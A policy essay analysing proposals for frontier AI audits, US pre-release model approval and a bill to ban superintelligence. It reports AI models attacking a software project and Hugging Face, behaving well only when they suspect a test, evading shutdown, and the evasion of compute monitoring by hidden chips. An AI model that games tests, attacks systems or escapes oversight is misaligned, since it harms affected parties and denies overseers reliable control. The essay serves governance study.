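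OpenAI also brought in other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Outsiders would need considerably more access to find out why the models behaved as they did. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. A law could grant the right to search at little cost, but the experiments would be much more expensive because they require retraining models.

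### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it classifies a situation as a test. This matters most for claims about how the model will act once people are using it, because the assessor needs to know what it does when it treats the situation as real.

Suppose a model might do something harmful in real work but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. An assessor runs 3,000 tests and sees no harm. How reassuring this is depends on how often the model was suspicious:

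| Share of tests in which the model suspected a test | Tests that reveal anything | Highest plausible rate of harm in real work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | About 10% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

The assessor does not know which row applies. A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions a test, but a model can suspect one without writing that down. Running more tests doesn't help if the last row applies.

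In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, so a belief that nothing was real probably doesn't fully explain its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so the attack rate alone can't show whether they have become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

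Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An assessor inside the company can read the logs of its everyday work, which show the model doing tasks that it has less reason to treat as tests. These logs are the best evidence available, and they might reveal a problem that no formal test would find.

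But logs only record what a model has done, not what it would do with more power or in a new situation. The company's own researchers don't know that, and an assessor with full access to the company's systems would face the same difficulty. Reading a model's intentions from its internal workings might eventually solve this, and Goodfire's research is a step in that direction, but nobody can do it reliably today. So a law that requires an auditor to certify how a model will behave is flawed, because it requires a judgment that auditors can't yet make.

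### Legal duties and proposed standards

California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework. An assessor who compared the framework with the company's logs would have the evidence the attorney general needs to prove such a statement false.

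The EU relies on a mixture of law and voluntary commitments. Developers of the most capable models can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception is realistic, but it gives companies little reason to search hard. The Act itself gives the Commission a stronger power, to appoint independent experts who evaluate a model on its behalf without needing the company's invitation.

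American companies also pledged to the White House, under its Accord on Super Intelligence, that they would work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. The pledge evidently leaves the companies a good deal of discretion, since OpenAI and Anthropic have offered their assessors quite different access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale of four assurance levels that would make such differences visible. The lowest is an audit of limited length, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would rank near the bottom. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic might rank higher, but it doesn't seem designed to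 catch a company determined to hide something.

A common scale would make legal requirements more certain, because a law could require "level two" and everyone could look up what that meant. It would also discourage companies from calling every visit by an outsider an audit.

### Whether such audits are workable now

The case for requiring audits now is stronger than it was a year ago. There are only a few companies to examine, and they keep detailed electronic records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Assessors have shown that they can work quickly, notice when a company's wording is misleading and disagree with the company in public. They can check whether a company ran its monitors without being able to predict how its model will behave. Governments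 require financial audits even though auditors can't guarantee that a company will stay solvent.

This case holds on certainty as long as the law names the claims an auditor must check. A company and an official should usually agree on whether a test took place, what the score was and whether a filter withstood a specified amount of attack. They would agree much less often on whether the company had "adequately managed catastrophic risk". The law could let auditors give an opinion on future behaviour, provided they labelled it as an opinion.

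The cost looks modest. METR (2025) estimated that it could make good use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work, including risk assessment. If a permanent team at each of five developers cost that much a year, the total would be $25 million, well under the price of the chips for one training run at California's threshold.

Computing could add a lot to this cost. The three investigators at OpenAI used roughly $400,000 of free credits in six days, or about $22,000 per person per day. Most audits would involve less data, but a regulator shouldn't assume the company will always provide computing for free.

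Qualified assessors are harder to find than money. METR has assessed or worked with most of the leading developers and also gives technical help to the European AI Office, so the Office might have to ask METR for advice on judging METR's own work. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A law requiring audits of every frontier developer next year would probably produce either a few good audits or many superficial ones.

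Attackers can also use assessors to get into a company's systems. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and spent a large amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Making assessors work on the company's premises and devices, as OpenAI does, reduces the risk but lets the company watch what they are looking at.

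Enforcement is currently the weakest of the three, mainly for reasons a legislature could fix. A company can narrow the questions, refuse further records, redact the evidence and decline to renew the arrangement. It would help if the regulator appointed assessors for fixed terms, as it would with platform audits, and a law could give assessors a right of access. The law could also require that the regulator receive the full report and the public a redacted one, which would protect trade secrets without hiding a breach from the people who have to prove it.

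## Government approval before release in the United States

The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI can criticise a model, but they can't stop the company from releasing it. Under a licensing system, the company would need the government's permission before release. No US law requires this for AI models, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an order disclaiming any plan to require it. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to shut off two models worldwide.

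### A voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not yet release Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, reported that some officials then wanted an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's for new medicines. Trump planned to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allows 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

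Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic espionage. The NSA's director decides how well a model must do on classified tests of hacking ability to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model is covered and then let the government examine it before any outside partner gets it. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

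The government already had a civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May, CAISI had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews by 3 August, but an official would not describe its contents to reporters (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big companies had read it, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon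 and Haslett, 2026) reported an exemption that would help some of those developers, but without the text they could not check whether they qualified.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone. Even if the danger was real, the directive was badly designed, because the company could not carry it out as written. Five Democratic senators later set out the sequence of events in a letter, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

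The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic also said that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*). Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published neither the directive nor its evidence at the time, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

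The legal basis was also unclear. The most likely one, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, is a 2018 law on export controls. It lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but had never used them to cut off every foreigner. The June order did not prevent Commerce from using this existing power, because it states only that the order itself creates no licensing power.

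The Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic's staff had spent much of June meeting officials in Washington to argue their case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set conditions and Anthropic accepted them, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

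Smith wanted taxes to be certain so that a collector could not threaten to raise a bill and then bargain over it. Commerce had that kind of power over Anthropic in June. Such power is a problem even if nobody asks for a bribe, because a company losing business every day will agree to almost any condition, whether or not it makes the model safer.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

In early December the arrangements were still voluntary and gave no official the power to refuse a release. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), and on 3 December they agreed deadlines for carrying it out. Each company is supposed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor safety by the end of December, and to have minimum internal standards in place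 by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Some members of Congress want to go further. Warner's bill of July 2026 would make developers give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, but the government could not block the release, even if the NSA had not finished testing. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley comes closest to full licensing. It would require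 advanced systems to meet safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy before consumers could use them, according to Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*.

### What a licence requires

A licensing system has six steps, and the June order supplies only parts of the first four.

| Step | What must exist | What the June order provides |
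|---|---|---|
| Application | A definition that tells a developer whether its model needs approval | A classified threshold, which the developer can ask the government to apply |
| Evidence | A list of what the developer must submit | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Test | Agreed tests, with staff and computers to run them | Classified tests of hacking ability |
| Decision | A pass mark, a deadline and an official who can refuse | A ruling on whether the model is "covered", with no power to refuse release |
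| Appeal | Written reasons and an independent body to review them | Nothing |
| Renewal | A rule on which changes need a new test | Nothing |

Warner's bill shows how hard the first step, defining which models need approval, is. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). There is a good reason to include modified models, because a criminal can download a model and retrain it. But enough retraining can turn a weak model into a strong one, so a developer could not know which models the definition covered. The bill leaves the technical evaluations to a new federal board, which could fix this by limiting how much modification counts, say to 1 percent of the computing used to train the original model.

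The law must set a deadline for the agency's decision and specify what happens if the agency misses it. If a missed deadline means refusal, the agency can block a model by doing nothing. If it means approval, an agency with too few staff will approve models it has not finished reviewing.

Appeals are difficult when the tests are classified, because a company can't show that a test was faulty without seeing it. A court could let experts with security clearance examine the test on the company's behalf. The June order doesn't provide for this, and it expressly gives nobody a right they could enforce in court. In their letter, the senators asked what notice a company would get, how it could answer the evidence and whether it could appeal.

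Renewal may be the hardest step to administer. According to the Cato Institute, Fable 5 came back with new guardrails and handed requests to weaker models more often. The product therefore behaved differently in July than it had in June, even if the underlying model was the same. An agency that reviewed every such change would keep falling behind. A developer that changed its model every two weeks would have replaced it twice before a 30-day review of the first version ended.

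### The comparison with drugs

A company that wants to sell a heart drug must tell the FDA which patients it is for and what it should do for them. Suppose 10,000 patients take the drug and 10,000 similar patients take a placebo. Over a year, 400 people in the first group and 500 in the second have heart attacks. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials. The FDA can weigh that benefit against the side effects in the same patients.

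A general-purpose model gives an agency much less to work with:

| | New drug | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A named condition | Almost anything a user asks for |
| Who takes part in the test | Patients like those who will take the drug | Testers, who may not think of what users and criminals will try |
| Outcome measured | For example, heart attacks within a year | Harms of many kinds, some of which have never happened |
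| Who is at risk | Mainly the patient | Often someone who has never used the model |
| Changes after approval | Few, and the FDA reviews the important ones | New versions, tools and filters within weeks |

Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, similarly argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks can be measured, whereas a language model receives a nearly infinite range of inputs. Lyons points out that developers with full access to their own models still can't stop them from generating false information, and doubts that a government programme could do better at certifying a model as "safe".

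Drug approval leaves some risks unknown. Rare side effects often appear only after a drug goes on sale, and American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for conditions the company never studied. The FDA deals with this partly by approving a drug for a stated use rather than declaring it safe in general, and an AI agency could do the same. But a patient usually needs a doctor's agreement to use a drug in an untested way, while people can use a chatbot for untested purposes without asking anyone.

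### The case for approval

Requiring approval before release addresses a problem that weakens most other AI rules. When the government has to prove a breach, a company benefits from keeping poor records and not looking for problems, whereas missing evidence counts against a company that has to earn approval. Approval also comes before any harm, which matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The reported exemption for lower-cost open models is therefore hard to defend, unless those models are too weak to be dangerous.

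The number of companies is also small. Six signed the White House accord, few enough for an agency to know each of them well. In September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent examination of models before deployment. Its members ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. Anthropic itself said during the Fable dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

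Approval before release depends on someone being able to say what evidence would be enough. No developer can meet a legal requirement to prove that a model is safe for every use. Under such a requirement, officials would have to refuse every model or decide for themselves which failures to overlook.

### Critics who disagree with one another

The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, objects mainly to the discretion officials have. It calls the present system "a licensing system in disguise" and says that nobody knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous to release or what would have made it safe enough. It also fears that a president could use such a system to punish companies he dislikes. Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Cato also dislikes the FDA's approach,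 but prefers it to the present system because the FDA must decide on technical grounds and companies can challenge its decisions. Cato wants Congress to write clear limits into law.

Lyons would prefer no approval system. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily pay licensing costs, but a start-up would find it much harder. Lyons would rely on companies' concern for their reputations and on lawsuits after harm occurs, and cites Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos as proof that this can work. But that was a single company's decision, and three months later OpenAI's in-house testing produced the attack on Hugging Face. Lawsuits also work only if the victim can identify who caused the harm and that party can pay for the damage.

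Hatheway, in Tech Policy Press, complained in May that the planned review would be too weak because it would carry no consequences, the companies would help design it, and intelligence officials would look at national security but ignore matters such as privacy. Hatheway wants research institutes with their own computers and stable funding to test models and publish the results, and approvingly cites the FDA as an example of the outside testing rules that AI lacks.

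Congress could meet most of Cato's objections with a well-drafted statute, and most of Hatheway's with funding and legal powers. But it would have to do both together, because giving the testers power to block a model before writing down the standard would make the problem Cato describes worse. Better drafting can't resolve Lyons's doubt about certifying a model as safe, though the statute could avoid the issue by having the agency certify a narrower claim.

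### A narrower licence

Suppose a law covered only hacking and biological weapons, and each had a fixed test. For hacking, the agency would give the model 200 tasks with its safeguards on, and the company could release the model if it completed fewer than 20. The kinds of task, the scoring and the pass mark would be public, but the tasks would be secret. China's tests for chatbots already have a published pass mark. The NSA's threshold is secret, so a developer can't work out in advance whether it will be covered.

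Chance would still affect the results of models near the threshold. A model that completes 8 percent of such tasks in the long run should pass but would fail about 18 percent of the time, while one that completes 12 percent should fail but would pass about 16 percent of the time. If the developer of the second model could try five times with fresh tasks and needed to pass only once, its chance of passing would be about 59 percent, so the law would have to limit retakes. Using 800 tasks would bring both error rates below 4 percent.

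A fixed test could also have settled much of the argument over Fable 5. Skilled people can probably jailbreak any current model to some extent, so a rule against all jailbreaks would ban every current model. The senators asked how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. Under the narrow licence, an examiner would rerun the tasks using the jailbreak. If the model still completed fewer than 20, the jailbreak would need to be fixed, but the model could stay on the market.

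Officials would still have to choose the pass mark, which no experiment can determine. The skills that help a criminal break into a network also help its owner defend it. According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July attack because American models refused to help. A strict pass mark would keep more tools from both defenders and attackers. But under a fixed list, officials would make this choice once and in public, rather than privately for each company.

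The list would also go out of date, so the agency would need to add tests after giving companies notice. The agency would also need an emergency power for dangers not on the list. Congress could limit that power by requiring the agency to give written reasons on the first day and by having any suspension end after two weeks unless a judge extended it.

### How the two versions compare

General approval is inherently weak on certainty, because neither a company nor an official can at present observe how a model will behave in uses nobody has tried. They would often disagree about whether it was "safe", which leaves the official free to treat similar companies differently. The narrow licence largely passes on certainty, because both sides can run the test and count the results. But passing the test shows much less, because a model might recognise the test and hold back, or be dangerous in a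 way that isn't on the list. An official who called a model "safe" because it passed would therefore mislead people.

The cost of either system depends on how many versions need a test. If ten developers each submitted six versions a year, and six people spent 30 working days on each, the agency would need about 50 full-time testers. If every fortnightly update needed the same review, it would need more than 200. Under a narrow licence, the agency can keep the number down by running a short version of the test and repeating the full one only if the score has risen. A general review has no equivalent shortcut, since any change might matter to some use. Under both systems, customers go without a useful product while they wait for approval.

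Approval does best on enforcement, because a company can't sell a model to the public in secret. An inspector could also compare digital fingerprints of the weights to check that the company was selling the version it had submitted. The penalties would need to be large. Warner's bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 a day for denying the NSA access, while a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day.

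But approval before release doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Neither kind of licence would have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Lawmakers could also require approval before internal use, but then the agency would lose its main advantage in enforcement, because outsiders can't see what a company runs on its own computers.

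## A bill to ban superintelligence

An agency that approves models has to decide how much danger it will accept. A ban avoids that decision, provided people can recognise what it forbids. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI that surpasses human abilities. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. But *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a British bill with the same aim, and anyone drafting such a law will face many of the same difficulties.

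### What the bill would forbid

| Part of the bill | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody may ever build or deploy it |
| Ban on "precursor" traits | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six listed traits |
| Pause | Work stops at once on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | It writes safety rules, reviews companies' plans before development and approves systems before public release |
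| Charters | After the pause, a company needs one from the department to build or sell advanced AI |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases, with criminal liability for reckless as well as deliberate violations |

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power.

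The first definition depends on which humans a model is compared with, and on which tasks. A model that beats the average adult on 70 of 100 tasks but beats specialists on only 20 would be illegal if the comparison group is average adults, but legal if it is specialists. The department could settle this by publishing the tasks and the comparison group. The second definition is harder to fix, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity, and a failed attempt in a simulation would prove little.

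The sponsors have also described the target in different ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance, whereas the bill introduced three weeks later covers only those that exceed it. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI that people can no longer control or turn off. The interview has no legal force, but the difference matters because a simple computer worm can be almost impossible to stop, while a highly capable model might shut down whenever someone asks.

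The pause has a clear beginning, because a company can calculate whether a planned training run will reach 10²⁵ operations, as it already must in the EU. But the pause ends only when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, and government departments nearly always have vacancies. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave a few posts empty. Congress could fix this by setting a required number of staff or an end date.

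### Testing the traits

The bill defines a precursor trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Del Schlangen discusses two of them in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026): a system's capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and its capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping people design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and a system modifying its own functions. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), also included the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

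| Ability | Could a company know before training? | Could an official prove it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | It could expect some effect but not know how large | "Automates", often, from work logs; "greatly accelerates", rarely |
| Hacks past restrictions | Probably, for any model that will be good at writing code | Yes, with a fixed test |
| Helps design weapons | Only roughly | Partly, by comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't |
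| Deceives humans | Yes, since nearly any chatbot can | Yes, very easily |
| Modifies its own functions | Yes, if the law defined "functions" | Yes, from records of what it changed |
| Subverts shutdown commands | No | Only if someone catches it |

Scaling laws predict how well a model will perform on average, but don't reliably predict a particular ability. A company planning a larger coding model can be almost certain that it will be better at hacking, but can't tell whether it will resist being turned off.

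Punishing recklessness solves part of this problem. In American criminal law, a person is reckless if they consciously ignore a serious risk, so a prosecutor would not have to show that the company knew what its model would do. An internal forecast that the model would probably help people make nerve gas might be enough to prove recklessness, but this also gives companies a reason not to write forecasts.

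Proof after training is easier for a prosecutor in one respect, because one demonstration of the ability is enough, as with a failed safeguard. It is much worse for a company that wants to obey the law, because no number of clean tests can show that its model lacks the ability.

Deception is the easiest trait to prove but also the least useful. In 2019 researchers built Pluribus, a poker program that beat professional players, partly by bluffing. Training it cost about $150 in computing. A ban on systems that deceive humans would cover Pluribus if read literally. A court would probably refuse to convict anyone over a poker program, perhaps because bluffing at cards could not lead to superintelligence. But US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand, and a law that uses a phrase like "could lead to" is open to that challenge.

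### The objection that the systems already exist

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. The best evidence for this comes from the sponsors, who stated in their press release that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as banned traits.

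Casar came closest to answering the objection two months before the article was published. Roll Call reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The bill would not affect a small program that reads X-rays, unless the program had one of the traits. But Casar's remarks don't answer the objection, which concerns the general-purpose models that people use every day.

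The sponsors probably meant the traits as warnings about future systems but set the threshold too low. They could argue that they do want to ban the current models that meet it, because those models are already too dangerous. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that their announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face. But the rest of the bill makes little sense if that was their intent. A pause on advanced systems would be unnecessary if possessing one were a crime, and the department could not sensibly grant a charter for a model that the same law forbids.

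The ban on possession would also be unenforceable. Meta announced in 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times. Many were repeat downloads, but copies are now on computers all over the world, and an inspector could not detect them from outside. Congress could drop the word "possess", or apply it only to companies with large data centres.

### A ban on AI that builds better AI

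In November Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He then called for a "skinny bill" on RSI alone in the next Congress. Representative Ro Khanna had already announced a bill that included a temporary ban, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Sanders bill, which, according to Schlangen, mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

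A ban on using AI to improve AI would be hard to apply narrowly, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. An engineer who asked a chatbot to fix a bug in a training program would break the law. So would a company that used one model to grade another's answers during training, as Anthropic described doing in 2022. The ban would stop nearly all work at these companies, which may be what some of its supporters want, but it would then amount to a general pause.

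Lawmakers could instead ban AI research that runs without human control. A company might respond by having an employee spend ten minutes each morning approving 200 AI-designed experiments, or three seconds on each. New York's hiring law has much the same weakness, because an employer can escape it by claiming that a manager's judgment counts for more than the software's score.

A workable rule would have to cover something that leaves a record. For example, Congress could forbid companies from letting an AI agent start a training run above 10²³ operations unless a named employee had approved it. An inspector could compare the approvals with the login records and the list of runs. This would prevent some dangerous accidents, such as an agent secretly training its own successor, but it would do little to slow progress, because people could keep approving the runs. So the narrower ban is enforceable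 only in a version much weaker than its supporters want.

### The case for a ban

The strongest administrative argument for a ban is that a regulator could track the hardware used to train leading AI models. A few companies design the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. Training a leading model requires tens of thousands of these chips, housed in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. The chip seller, the power company and the local planning office all keep records of this independently of the AI developer. Tax offices catch most cheating on wages because employers report wages independently, and an AI regulator could use the records of a few hundred suppliers in the same way.

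A clear prohibition also leaves less to dispute. If a law forbids training runs above a certain size, officials only have to prove that a run exceeded the limit. The company can't argue in its defense that its model is well behaved or that its tests were better than a rival's. Enforcing the law would take far fewer experts than running a licensing system, at least while the limit stayed high.

Sanders had already proposed a rule of this kind. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. A building inspector can enforce that by looking at a construction site. But the moratorium could block a data centre meant to store hospital records, and it would not stop an existing one from training a dangerous model. Like the window tax,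 it targets something visible, which makes it both easy to administer and badly aimed.

### What inspectors could see

Inspectors at a declared site could count the chips, read the electricity meter and check serial numbers against the manufacturer's sales records, but none of this would show what the chips were computing. Training a new model and answering users' questions can use the same chips, and their patterns of power use are becoming more alike. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of answers as part of its training, so from outside the work can look much like answering users' questions.

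In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data and the program.
3. An inspector picks some chips at random and reads their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which declared run produced those weights.
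5. The inspector repeats a small part of that run to see whether the result matches.

Random checks are efficient. If 1 percent of the chips at a site took part in a secret run, an inspector who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one that did. But the method needs trustworthy software on every chip, and it misses chips at undeclared sites.

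Inspectors would also miss much of the research that makes training more efficient. Patel and Han measured the gains from better training data in experiments of at most 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 chip can perform in about seven hours. Inspectors couldn't stop that kind of work without searching offices and universities.

### How much computing could escape notice

Smuggling gives a rough idea of how many chips can go missing. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that 140,000 got through in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The table shows what different numbers of chips could do if they were all H100s running at 40 percent of full speed for a year.

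| Undeclared chips | Power needed, with cooling | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts, as much as 1,200 American homes | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 140,000 | About 200 megawatts | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |

A thousand chips would therefore be enough to break the bill's limit within a year, and they would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Even at the lowest smuggling estimate, there would be enough chips for a training run above California's threshold. Newer chips are more than twice as fast, so an evader would need fewer of them.

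These figures exaggerate the danger in one way, because the smuggled chips went to many buyers and nobody seems to have gathered them for a single secret run. A 200-megawatt site would be hard to hide from satellites and power companies. An evader could split the chips among 140 warehouses, but training works best when chips exchange data constantly over very fast connections. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model across three continents by having each site work alone for a while before sharing its results. That run used only about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the bill's limit. A secret run of 10²⁵ operations at one site is plausible today, but one of 10²⁷ would be very risky.

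Someone working on a secret project could also report it. If 200 people worked on the project and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year would be about 87 percent. With 20 people, the chance would be about 18 percent. A government could choose loyal staff and frighten them into silence, so the true chances might be much lower.

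### Checking another country

American courts can order searches of American companies, but they can't order searches in China. The bill leaves this problem to diplomacy, telling the new department to seek international agreements with the State Department's help. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, supports an AI agency and might accept a temporary pause. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed a permanent ban that only the United States would observe. Khanna wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

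*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, reviews ten ways to check compliance with such an agreement. Some, such as satellite images, customs data and informers, need no permission from the other country. Others need access to data centres and chip factories, or chips that report their own location and use. The first group is better for finding a large hidden site, and the second for showing what a known site is doing.

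The technology for the second job is not ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that countries could eventually use six largely independent layers of checks, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, so that if one layer failed, another might still catch a violation. But many of the devices had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

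Nuclear inspections show why the search for undeclared sites matters. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but missed a secret programme to enrich uranium. Governments later agreed on a protocol that gives inspectors wider access. AI inspectors would have a harder task in one respect, because a training run doesn't leave traces that a laboratory can detect in dust, as enriched uranium does.

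### A banned ability or a limit on computing

Congress could easily correct many of this bill's faults. It could define recursive self-improvement, delete "could lead to", specify when the department counts as staffed, and define each trait by a measurable threshold above what today's models can do. Any ban on an ability would still have other faults. The developer would have to train the model before finding out whether it was legal, and a model that detected the test might perform below its ability.

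A limit on training compute avoids both of those problems but has others of its own:

| | Ban on an ability | Limit on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Poor, because nobody can be sure what a model will do before training it | Good for a single large run, less so for merged or distilled models |
| Economy | Poor, because officials must keep testing every strong model | Good while the limit is high, worse as it falls |
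| Enforcement | Good against a public model that shows the ability, poor against a hidden one | Good against large sites, poor against small undeclared ones |
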